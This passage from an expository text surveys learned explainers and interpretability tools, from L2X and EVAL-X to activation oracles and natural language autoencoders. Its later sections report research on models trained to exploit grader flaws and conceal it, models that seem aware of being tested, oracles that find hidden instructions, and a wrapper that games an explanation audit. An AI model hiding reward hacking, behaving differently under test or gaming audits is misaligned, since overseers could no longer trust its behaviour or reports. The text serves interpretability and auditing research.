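The learned explainer is over 6,000 times faster than ordinary SHAP, but its error is more than three times as large. Chuang and colleagues attribute such losses of accuracy to the explainer learning a general pattern of explanations instead of concentrating on one case. A lender that can leave SHEAR running overnight doesn't need a learned explainer for a table like this. The case for using one is stronger when the model is so large that every query takes a lot of computation, or when someone is waiting for the answer.

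### A selector and a predictor

CoRTX produces a score for every feature. Another common kind of learned explainer picks out a few features and leaves the rest unmentioned. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced the best-known design, L2X, which trains two networks together. The selector chooses features, and the predictor tries to work out the model's output from the chosen features alone. Training repeats five steps:

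1. Run f on an input x and record its output, y. This needs no true labels, so any supply of realistic inputs will do.
2. Give x to the selector, which scores every feature and draws k of them, with higher-scoring features more likely to come up. The developer sets k.
3. Replace all the other features with zeros.
4. Give the result to the predictor, which assigns a probability to each possible output of f.
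5. Adjust both networks to raise the probability that the predictor gives to y.

In symbols, training looks for the selector and predictor that maximise

E[ log q(y | x_S) ]

where S is the set of features the selector chose for x, x_S is what remains of x after step 3, q is the predictor's probability, and E is the average over inputs. The logarithm is 0 when the predictor is certain of the right output, −0.69 when it gives it even odds, and −2.3 when it gives it one chance in ten. Chen and colleagues derive this objective from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Raising the objective raises a lower bound on the information that the chosen features carry about f's output.

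Step 2 makes the selector hard to train. Each feature is either kept or dropped, so a tiny change to its score usually has no effect and doesn't show which way to adjust the selector. During training, L2X therefore multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. INVASE, a similar method that Yoon and colleagues published in 2019, keeps the all-or-nothing choice and estimates the right adjustment from random draws. It also has no fixed k, because the selector gives each feature its own probability of inclusion and the objective subtracts a penalty, λ, for every feature included.

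After training, the developer no longer needs the predictor. The selector scores a new applicant's features in one pass, and the k highest-scoring features are the explanation. Like LIME, L2X needs only f's inputs and outputs. LIME assumes that features contribute separately, but L2X doesn't, so it can in principle pick out two features that matter only in combination.

### Ninety-six per cent accuracy from one pixel

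Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, tested L2X on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They used the true digits as y instead of a model's outputs, which the same objective allows. With k set to 1, the predictor received only one pixel of each image but classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. An ordinary network given all 784 pixels scored 97.8%.

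No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector, however, sees the whole image. It can recognise the digit itself and then report it to the predictor by its choice of pixel:

| Digit the selector recognises | Pixel it chooses | What the predictor learns to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st in the top row | 0 |
| 1 | 2nd in the top row | 1 |
| … | … | … |
| 9 | 10th in the top row | 9 |

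The pixel's brightness plays no part in this code. Naming one of ten digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and a choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits. If the selector can also choose no pixel, it has 785 possible signals, enough to also convey 78 levels of confidence in each digit. Someone who looked at the chosen pixel to find out what distinguishes a 7 from other digits would learn only which position this selector uses to signal a 7.

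Both networks reach this code just by maximising the objective. Jethani and colleagues proved in a first lemma that it is the best possible solution under three conditions: the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and the objective penalises every extra feature. The best-scoring selector then never chooses more than one feature per case. A lender's table with six features and two possible decisions meets these conditions. The selector could select "savings" for every refusal and "income" for every approval, and the predictor would be right every time, but every refused applicant would receive a letter giving her savings as the reason.

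### The feature that decides which others count

A second lemma concerns models that use different features for different people. Suppose f uses savings if the applicant is self-employed and income if she has an employer. An accurate explanation has to mention her type of employment, because it determines which other feature f uses. But a selector trained with a predictor can leave it out. When the predictor receives savings, it can infer that the applicant is self-employed, since the selector would otherwise have sent income.

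Jethani and colleagues call such features control flow features. They proved that if the answer comes from a tree whose end points each use a different set of features, the best-scoring selector omits any feature that appears only at the branches. Their medical example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal value means a heart scan is the best guide to a patient's risk of death, while a normal value may make a chest X-ray more useful. An explainer of this kind would highlight the scan or the X-ray but omit troponin.

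In practice the explainer often omits the feature that decides which others matter, but not always, because training rarely reaches the best possible solution. On three artificial datasets where one such feature mattered in every case, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

This is a serious weakness for anyone checking a model for discrimination. If a lender's model used age only to decide whether to examine savings or income, the explainer would tend to leave out age, the feature a regulator was looking for.

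### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Researchers usually score these explainers by the predictor's accuracy, which cannot reveal the code because the predictor has learned it. Training a new predictor on the selector's choices doesn't help, since it can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues devised a test, EVAL-X, that uses a separate evaluator network. They train the evaluator on inputs in which each feature is hidden at random with probability one half. The pattern of hidden features then carries no information about the answer, so the evaluator cannot learn the code from it and learns to rely on the visible values. They then give the evaluator the selector's choices and measure its accuracy.

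They also proposed a repair, REAL-X, which trains its predictor the same way as the evaluator. The selector is still trained to improve the predictor's output, but the predictor never adapts to the selector, so the two cannot develop a shared code. To check that any improvement came from this change, they built a control, BASE-X, which differs from REAL-X only in that its two networks are trained together.

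| Method, on MNIST | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the pixels L2X chose were nearly worthless as evidence. The comparison puts L2X at a disadvantage because the researchers used the fewest pixels that kept each method within 5% of the full network's accuracy, which was one for L2X. But a developer who wants short explanations would also use the fewest pixels possible.

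The results were similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell an enlarged heart from a normal one. L2X scored 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. About half the X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so both EVAL-X scores were close to chance. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' highlights on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and the others were between 2.29 and 3.57. These rankings show that REAL-X's highlights were plausible, meaning that they made medical sense. The EVAL-X scores are better evidence of whether the highlighted regions carried the information needed to classify the X-ray.

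### What EVAL-X misses

On the artificial datasets, REAL-X selected the control flow feature every time, but this made little difference to EVAL-X's scores. On the first dataset, EVAL-X scored 68.6% with REAL-X's selections and 68.4% with L2X's, even though L2X omitted the control flow feature in three cases out of four.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath explain why in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (2024). Under their definition, an explanation encodes if the choice of features gives information about the answer that the values of those features don't. The lender's example, a simplified version of one of theirs, shows how EVAL-X can fail to detect encoding. Suppose half the applicants are self-employed, half have good savings and half have good incomes, all independently. The model approves a self-employed applicant if her savings are good and an employed one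 if her income is good.

| Explanation | Probability the evaluator gives to the right answer | EVAL-X score | STRIPE-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows type of employment | 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Shows savings or income, whichever f used | 75% | −0.29 | −4.60 |
| Shows type of employment and whichever f used | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The scores are average logarithms, as in L2X's objective, so 0 is perfect. In the middle row, the evaluator's input shows good savings but not whether f used them. If f did, it approved the applicant; otherwise, its decision depended on her income and could have gone either way. The evaluator therefore gives approval a probability of 75%, although this explainer shows good savings only for applicants whom f approved.

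EVAL-X correctly ranks the complete explanation first. But if the developer allows only one feature, the complete explanation is unavailable, and EVAL-X gives the best score to the one that omits the deciding feature. REAL-X learns from the same kind of evaluator, so it has the same weakness. Puli and colleagues tested it on pictures made of four patches, in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal photographs set the answer. When limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the relevant animal and omitted the colour for every picture in the dataset.

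Their own test, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the choice of features adds about the answer, given their values)

In the middle row, the added information is 0.216 on the natural-logarithm scale. With α at 20, the value they used throughout, the penalty is 4.3. They proved that with a large enough α, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. This guarantee assumes that the developer can estimate the added information accurately, which requires training more networks. An explanation can also rank well without being useful. "Type of employment" in the top row scores above the encoding explanation, but it doesn't help the applicant understand why she was refused.

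Explainers that were not trained as selectors can also encode. Puli and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. The model had to judge the film and select every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below this task's encoding threshold of −0.69.

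People can also deliberately exploit EVAL-X. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a sham explainer for film reviews whose only information about the model was its verdict. It picked the ten words in the review that were most typical of that verdict in the training data. The evaluator's accuracy on those words was 83.7%, against the model's 92.5%, within the 10% drop they allowed before counting an explainer as encoding. A high EVAL-X score therefore shows that the selected words are good evidence for the verdict, but the model may have reached it from other words.

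### Opaque searches for counterfactuals

Learned explainers can also produce counterfactuals. They are attractive for text because transparent methods edit the words directly, and deleting or swapping words often leaves a sentence that nobody would write. An opaque method instead converts the sentence into a list of numbers inside a neural network, alters the numbers, and has a network turn them back into words.

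Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2024), in *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another Black Box?*, compared six methods that range from one extreme to the other:

- SEDC masks the words to which the classifier is most sensitive.
- Growing Net replaces words with related ones from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It tries one replacement, then two, and so on until the classifier's answer changes.
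- Growing Language works similarly, but finds its replacements with a language model's numerical representations of words.
- Polyjuice rewrites the sentence inside a network, guided by a readable instruction about the kind of change to make.
- xSPELLS adds random noise to the network's representation of the sentence.
- cfGAN uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce sentences that another cannot tell from real ones.

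They used three tasks (detecting fake news headlines, spam messages and negative film reviews) and three classifiers (a random forest, a small neural network and a version of the language model BERT). Each method tried to change the classifier's answer on 100 texts for every combination. These are the shares that succeeded with BERT:

| Method | Fake news | Spam | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
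| SEDC | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Growing Net | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Growing Language | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Polyjuice | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| xSPELLS | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| cfGAN | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Word-editing methods did best on fake news and film reviews. On spam, xSPELLS was clearly ahead, with success rates of 0.91 to 0.98 across the three classifiers, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for SEDC. Spam messages contain many special characters and informal spellings, which make useful edits harder to find.

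A text that changes the classifier's answer explains little if it barely resembles the original, and the opaque methods produced less similar texts. A small change to a network's numerical representation of a sentence can greatly change the wording, and xSPELLS altered the texts most. For the review "This is one of Polanski's best films", Growing Language changed "best" to "worst", and SEDC masked the last three words. The cfGAN version began "this is one of shot kingdom intelligence", from which the reader learns nothing about the classifier.

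Even so, cfGAN ranked first for plausibility, which the researchers measured by how easily a GPT language model could predict each word from those before it. SEDC and Polyjuice ranked last. The Polanski example is a reason to be cautious about this measure. cfGAN was also among the fastest, at about one second per text, but it first needed 72 to 113 minutes of training for each dataset. Growing Net took 1 to 11 seconds with no such training, and xSPELLS took 16 to 219 seconds.

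Delaunay and colleagues conclude that opaque methods can be overkill for tasks like these. Their results support this for short English texts, which averaged 12 to 21 words, though they designed two of the transparent methods themselves. The results are weaker evidence against opacity in general, because xSPELLS and cfGAN are equally opaque, yet one succeeded about eight times as often as the other on fake news. The study also didn't test a current large language model, which could probably write more natural edits than any of the six methods it compared.

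### Two models to troubleshoot

Rudin criticizes separate explainers for adding a second model to troubleshoot. This is a bigger problem when the explainer is learned, because the reviewer can't read the explainer either. If it attributes a refusal to age, the model that made the decision may not have used age.

The share of these alarms that are correct depends heavily on how rare the fault is. Suppose f misuses a feature in 2% of 10,000 cases, and the explainer flags 95% of those cases but also wrongly flags 5% of the others.

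| | Explainer reports misuse | No report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f misuses the feature | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| f does not | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 reports, about 28%, are real. If the misuse were ten times rarer, under 4% of the reports would be real. An explainer that is right 95% of the time can therefore give a reviewer mostly false reports. It is still useful for narrowing the search, because misuse occurs in only about one in 900 of the cases without a report, compared with one in 50 overall.

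These figures assume that the explainer's mistakes are random, but encoding produces systematic ones. An explainer that always omits control flow features would miss every case in which age determined what else f examined, so the lender would see no reports of them. A second explainer of the same design would not help, because it would probably omit the same features.

The input data can also be wrong. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or more COMPAS answers, over half of all forms will contain an error. If errors are independent, 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one, and about 25% will contain one in the 26 items and two ages that seem to enter the score. An explainer that receives the mistyped form can't identify the typing error. But a defendant with two prior offences might notice it if he reads that the score reflects five.

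### Checking the output instead of the explainer

A defender of opaque explainers can reply that the reviewer doesn't need to understand the explainer if they can check its output. Checking works well for counterfactuals. If cfGAN proposes a changed text, the developer runs f on it and sees whether the answer changes. The success rates above come from this check, so cfGAN's 91 failures out of 100 on fake news were visible at once. A lender could use any method, however obscure, to propose changes and send applicants only the ones that change f's answer.

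Another option is to try a fast opaque method first and a slower transparent one when the check fails. On film reviews with BERT, cfGAN takes about 1 second per text and fails on 52% of texts, while SEDC takes 21 seconds. Using SEDC only for the failures would take about 12 seconds per text on average. On fake news, cfGAN fails so often that the same arrangement would save almost no time.

One query confirms that the decision changes, but it doesn't show that a smaller change would have failed. It also doesn't show that the applicant could make the proposed change, although she can judge that herself.

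An importance score can't be checked in the same way, because no single run of f can confirm or refute a learned explainer's score of 0.3 for debt. The developer can calculate SHAP values the slow way for a sample of applicants and compare them with the explainer's scores, which shows how well the explainer imitates SHAP. But even exact SHAP values can mislead about whether a feature raises or lowers the output, so it is safer to query f directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise.

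A list of selected features falls between the two. If the selected features are said to have settled the decision, the developer can test this by holding them fixed, redrawing the others, and checking whether the output changes. For example, f might approve a self-employed applicant because of her good savings, with an explanation that mentions only savings. Redrawing her type of employment and income makes her an employee with a poor income a quarter of the time, and f then refuses her. Ten redraws would reveal the omission with 94% probability. The redrawn values must describe plausible applicants, or the test will show only how f handles impossible ones.

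Tests that delete features instead of redrawing them are easier to cheat. Comprehensiveness, a common score for text, measures how far a model's confidence drops when someone deletes the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues added a wrapper to a film-review model. The wrapper recognised texts with missing words and lowered the model's confidence for them. On complete reviews, the predictions and highlights stayed the same, but the score for one explainer rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. A model's owner could do the same to pass an audit. A counterfactual is harder to fake this way if it is an ordinary application, because the lender's model has no sign that it is part of a test. SEDC's masked sentences lack that protection because a wrapper could recognise the missing words.

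### Finding the explanations that went wrong

Checking every score the slow way would cancel the speed advantage, so some newer methods try to predict which explanations need checking. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, start with a learned explainer that usually imitates SHAP well but is sometimes badly wrong. It attributed a model's negative judgment of one pizza review to "Better than" and missed "not amazing".

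They estimate the risk of such an error in two ways. One is to train the explainer 20 times with different random seeds and measure how much the copies' scores vary for the same input. The other is to train another network to predict the explainer's error from the input. A developer then decides what share of cases should keep the fast explanation, and the method picks the ones with the lowest estimated risk. With that share set to half, the average squared error compared with carefully computed SHAP values was:

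| Dataset | All fast explanations | The half with the lowest estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| News popularity | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text | 0.032 | 0.007 |

The improvement was large on census incomes and toxic text but modest on news. On the two text datasets, sorting the explanations by the network's predicted errors worked almost as well as sorting them by the true errors.

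For the riskier cases, the method queries f to get a sampled estimate of the SHAP values and mixes it with the fast one:

final score = λ × fast score + (1 − λ) × sampled score

It sets λ separately for each level of estimated risk, using cases that have more careful estimates. If the fast score for debt is 0.30, the sampled score is 0.10 and λ is 0.25, the final score is 0.15. On two of the datasets, replacing the fast estimates with the sampled ones increased the error, but mixing them reduced it. The mixed score for the pizza review had an error of 0.07, down from 0.31.

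The method adds more opaque parts, either 19 extra copies of the explainer or a network that evaluates it. Their opacity matters less because a developer can test their warnings on a sample, against SHAP values computed the slow way. But all these errors measure distance from SHAP values, so an explanation with a low error can still have SHAP's own faults.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use f instead of the explainer to warn that an explanation may be unreliable. They measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from having too few similar cases in its training data. Across four tabular datasets, five kinds of model and four explainers, explanations tended to be less stable when this uncertainty was higher. It also helped distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.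 They suggest sending uncertain cases to a slower and better explainer, or postponing their explanations when the budget is limited. Postponing is harder to justify for a lender, because applicants with unusual circumstances would be left without reasons for their refusal.

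## Language models that explain language models

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe individual neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model. A neuron is a single unit whose value rises and falls as the model reads. GPT-4 was given passages labelled with a neuron's values and wrote a short description of what seemed to raise them. It then used the description to predict the neuron's values on other text, and the researchers scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real values. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat the OpenAI researchers' warning that this test doesn't distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely occurs alongside it, so a high-scoring description may fail on different text. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the descriptions later in 2023. They found that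 even the most confident ones had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal role in how GPT-2 handled the concepts described.

Newer explainers describe a whole activation instead of one neuron. They are language models, usually copies of the model they explain, so they are about as opaque as it is.

### Asking questions about an activation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation for each token at each layer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept these activations as input and answer questions about them. An activation oracle works in four steps:

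1. Run the model under study on some text and save its activations for one or more tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle. It contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes the prompt, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, near the start of its network.
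4. Read the oracle's answer.

Step 3 rescales the saved activation, v, to the same length as the oracle's own activation, h:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the oracle rescales it to (0, 5), adds it to h, and continues with (3, 9). This rescaling lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations.

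Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the model was told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about that behaviour. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations, a task that needs no human labels. Training took 10 hours of GPU time for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for a Llama model with 70 billion.

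They then tested the oracles on fine-tuned copies of the models that had learned something new, often something the copies would not reveal. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these copies.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the model gives hints about but never states | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals |
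| An encoded instruction that the model follows but never mentions | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that reads internals |
| Facts about 100 invented people, from a text containing only a name | About 14% | About 5% for the same model without oracle training |

The last row is for open models, but an oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35% on the same task. The facts were nowhere in the text, so the oracles must have got some information from the activations. But when asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people. An oracle is therefore most useful when a model will not answer. Even then, prompting may work better, since clever prompts extracted the encoded instructions more often than the oracle did.

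### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the public Qwen3 oracles on tasks further from their training. The oracles' answers were often too vague to disprove, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. The paper attributes many of the apparent successes to text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the words near an activation and answers from them. This is easy for the oracles to learn because they are trained mostly to predict nearby words. Text inversion gives the user no new information, because the user already has the text.

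Standard tests can fail to show whether an explainer uses the model's internals. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that, on datasets used in earlier work, explainers could succeed without access to those internals. A fair test therefore needs to compare the explainer with a second language model that receives the text but no activations. If the second model does as well, the activations have not improved the explainer's results.

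An oracle can also draw a conclusion that the model never drew. Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but doesn't combine them to infer that the user is Irish. An oracle that is good at guessing nationality might combine them itself. An auditor looking for discrimination would then blame the model for an inference that only the oracle made.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to reduce these problems with better training data. They had another language model split the target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. The oracle had to answer the question from the first part's activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, trained it on text that the target model had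 written, and added the activations more strongly.

Together, these changes raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for being specific rose from 0.076 to only 0.205, so vagueness remained a problem. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal, although they found the new oracles much easier to work with.

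They also found that some earlier tests had been too harsh. On a test of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle tended to answer "No" to everything and was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But it gave "Yes" more weight when the reply was sycophantic. It ranked a sycophantic reply above an ordinary one 83% of the time, so it had picked up useful information that its yes-or-no answers didn't show.

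Oracles give no reliable sign of when they are guessing, but repeating the question can help. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. For 1,000 questions, their percentages work out as follows:

| | Answers accepted | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 1,000 | 466 | 534 |
| Accept only if eight of ten agree | 194 | 183 | 11 |

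This is worthwhile for someone who would rather have no answer than a false one, although it discards 283 right answers. It was tested on one-word secrets, where agreement is easy to measure. It also can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time, such as always attributing its own inference to the model.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, but natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not need such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced NLAs at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. In an NLA, the input is an activation and the code is a few short paragraphs of English.

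An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train them as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of ordinary text and writes down what a language model might be using to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This is the warm start.
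2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of a new activation.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors. It also adjusts the verbalizer, through reinforcement learning, to favour the descriptions that led to the smallest errors. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from the style of the warm start.

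Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is the R² used earlier for surrogates, applied to activations. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the rebuilt activations' average squared error to the real activations' average squared distance from their mean. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a recipe's activation is (4, 0) and a contract's is (0, 4), so their mean is (2, 2). Each activation differs from the mean by 2 in both numbers, so its squared distance is 4 + 4 = 8. If the reconstructor returns (3, 1) for the recipe and (1, 3) for the contract, each squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, and the score is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

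Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. The descriptions became more informative as the score rose, judging by five tests with known answers.

### What the score leaves unchecked

In the example, suppose the verbalizer describes the recipe as "a contract" and the contract as "a recipe". If the reconstructor learns to turn "a contract" into (3, 1) and "a recipe" into (1, 3), the score is still 0.75, although both descriptions are false. Reconstruction tests whether the text carries enough information to rebuild the activation, not what the text means to a person. The reconstructor is also as opaque as the verbalizer, and because the two train together, they can develop a private code, as selectors and predictors can.

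Šekrst and Geld frame the problem as the difference between identifying something and describing it. A loan officer may know which applicant a colleague means by "the woman in the red coat", even if the coat is orange, but the phrase gives no reason for refusing her a loan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the score requires readable text. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their scores rose. They tested the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text rather than in quirks of wording.

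Text with an ordinary meaning can still be false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) audited a public NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by replacing specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, with false alternatives. If the reconstructor used a claim, changing it should have made the rebuilt activation worse, but this happened for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The score held up after paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were hidden, so it seems to depend on the general subject and not on the details.

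The 2% is a lower limit, because the reconstruction test recovered a topic only 28% of the time in a control where Dingeto knew the activation contained it. The details may also have been missing from the activation, since a simple decoder was only about a third as accurate on specific facts as on the general subject. If so, no verbalizer could have reported them reliably.

Dingeto did find private codes in small artificial worlds, where he knew exactly what each activation contained. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. He then gave the same descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. In the parts of the text that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims continued to work. Anyone who trains an NLA can use the same check. It detects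 wording that only one reconstructor can decode, but not false details that affect neither reconstruction.

The warm start has a large effect on how much of an NLA's output is true. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B that differed only in their warm starts. One learned from Claude's ordinary descriptions, and the other from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged whether the NLAs' claims were true of the input text.

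| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Score after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two final scores are almost equal, although one NLA made about ten times as many true claims as the other. With the ordinary warm start, training raised the score while the share of true claims fell by almost two-thirds. The false descriptions usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly and stayed close to the text's subject, which may have been enough to rebuild most of the activation.

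Training removed some kinds of nonsense. When every warm-start description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer stopped producing that sentence within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

These experiments used a small model and little training data. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more truthful: about 64% of its claims about a text's theme are true, compared with 28% of its claims about names and 24% of those about other details. Even so, its score is 0.61, lower than the scores of both Qwen NLAs. Comparing the scores of different NLAs therefore can't show which one is more truthful.

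### Which sentences to believe

A user can check an NLA's claims about the text by reading the text. For instance, when the text was about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a particular source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that could separate true claims from false ones and found three:

- Claims about themes are true more often than claims about details.
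- Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are true more often than those that appear once.
- Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

The third sign would be the most useful, because readers could then use the reconstructor to check each sentence. But it holds only on average, and they call the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims. The reconstructor is also easy to fool. Dingeto edited false descriptions to keep their scores high, and the edits prevented about 87% of the drop in score that the false claims would otherwise have caused.

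All three signs come from claims about the text. Users mostly want to know about the model, for example whether it suspects somebody is testing it, and no text can confirm that. An NLA that is accurate about a text's themes may be equally accurate about the model's suspicions, but nobody has been able to measure this directly.

### Findings confirmed by other means

The best evidence for NLAs comes from cases where researchers could check an NLA's suggestion by another method. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over five such conversations. In each, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before the model began using it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in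 the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

This led the researchers to suspect the training data. They guessed that someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, and they later found examples of this. The data would be faulty even if the NLA had suggested the problem by luck, so the discovery doesn't depend on the NLA being reliable. It does show that an NLA can save researchers time by helping them decide where to look.

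In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. An attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyming couplet, the NLA's description referred to a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although the edit fully worked only about half the time. In a second test, the model's instructions gave a reward for even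 numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often.

The second test is more convincing, because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. Šekrst and Geld reply that the difference may have acted on the model like a new instruction. In their view, the test shows that the activation affects the choice, but not that it contains a belief about rewards. That is fair, but the distinction doesn't matter for many purposes. If an NLA's description correctly predicts what the model does when someone edits an activation, that is a reason to trust the description, just as passing the intervention test is a reason to trust a surrogate.

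Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs in a complete audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when the agent had no access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. When the agent could search the documents that had taught the model about the flaws, a simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

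The most widely reported results concern models' apparent awareness of being tested. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while writing code, the NLA's descriptions indicated such awareness in 16% of conversations, although the model's output never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a standard set of programming problems and under 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

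Nobody can compare these figures with the model's real beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the figures changed in the expected direction. They generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, and they rose or fell when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that recorded only "this prompt looks artificial" would behave in the same way. The objection seems right, so the figures give a company a reason to make a test more realistic, but they don't prove that the model recognised it as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise recommend them only for comparing one test with another. On a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, probably because it processed only 50 tokens of a very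 long reply.

### Rewarding true statements

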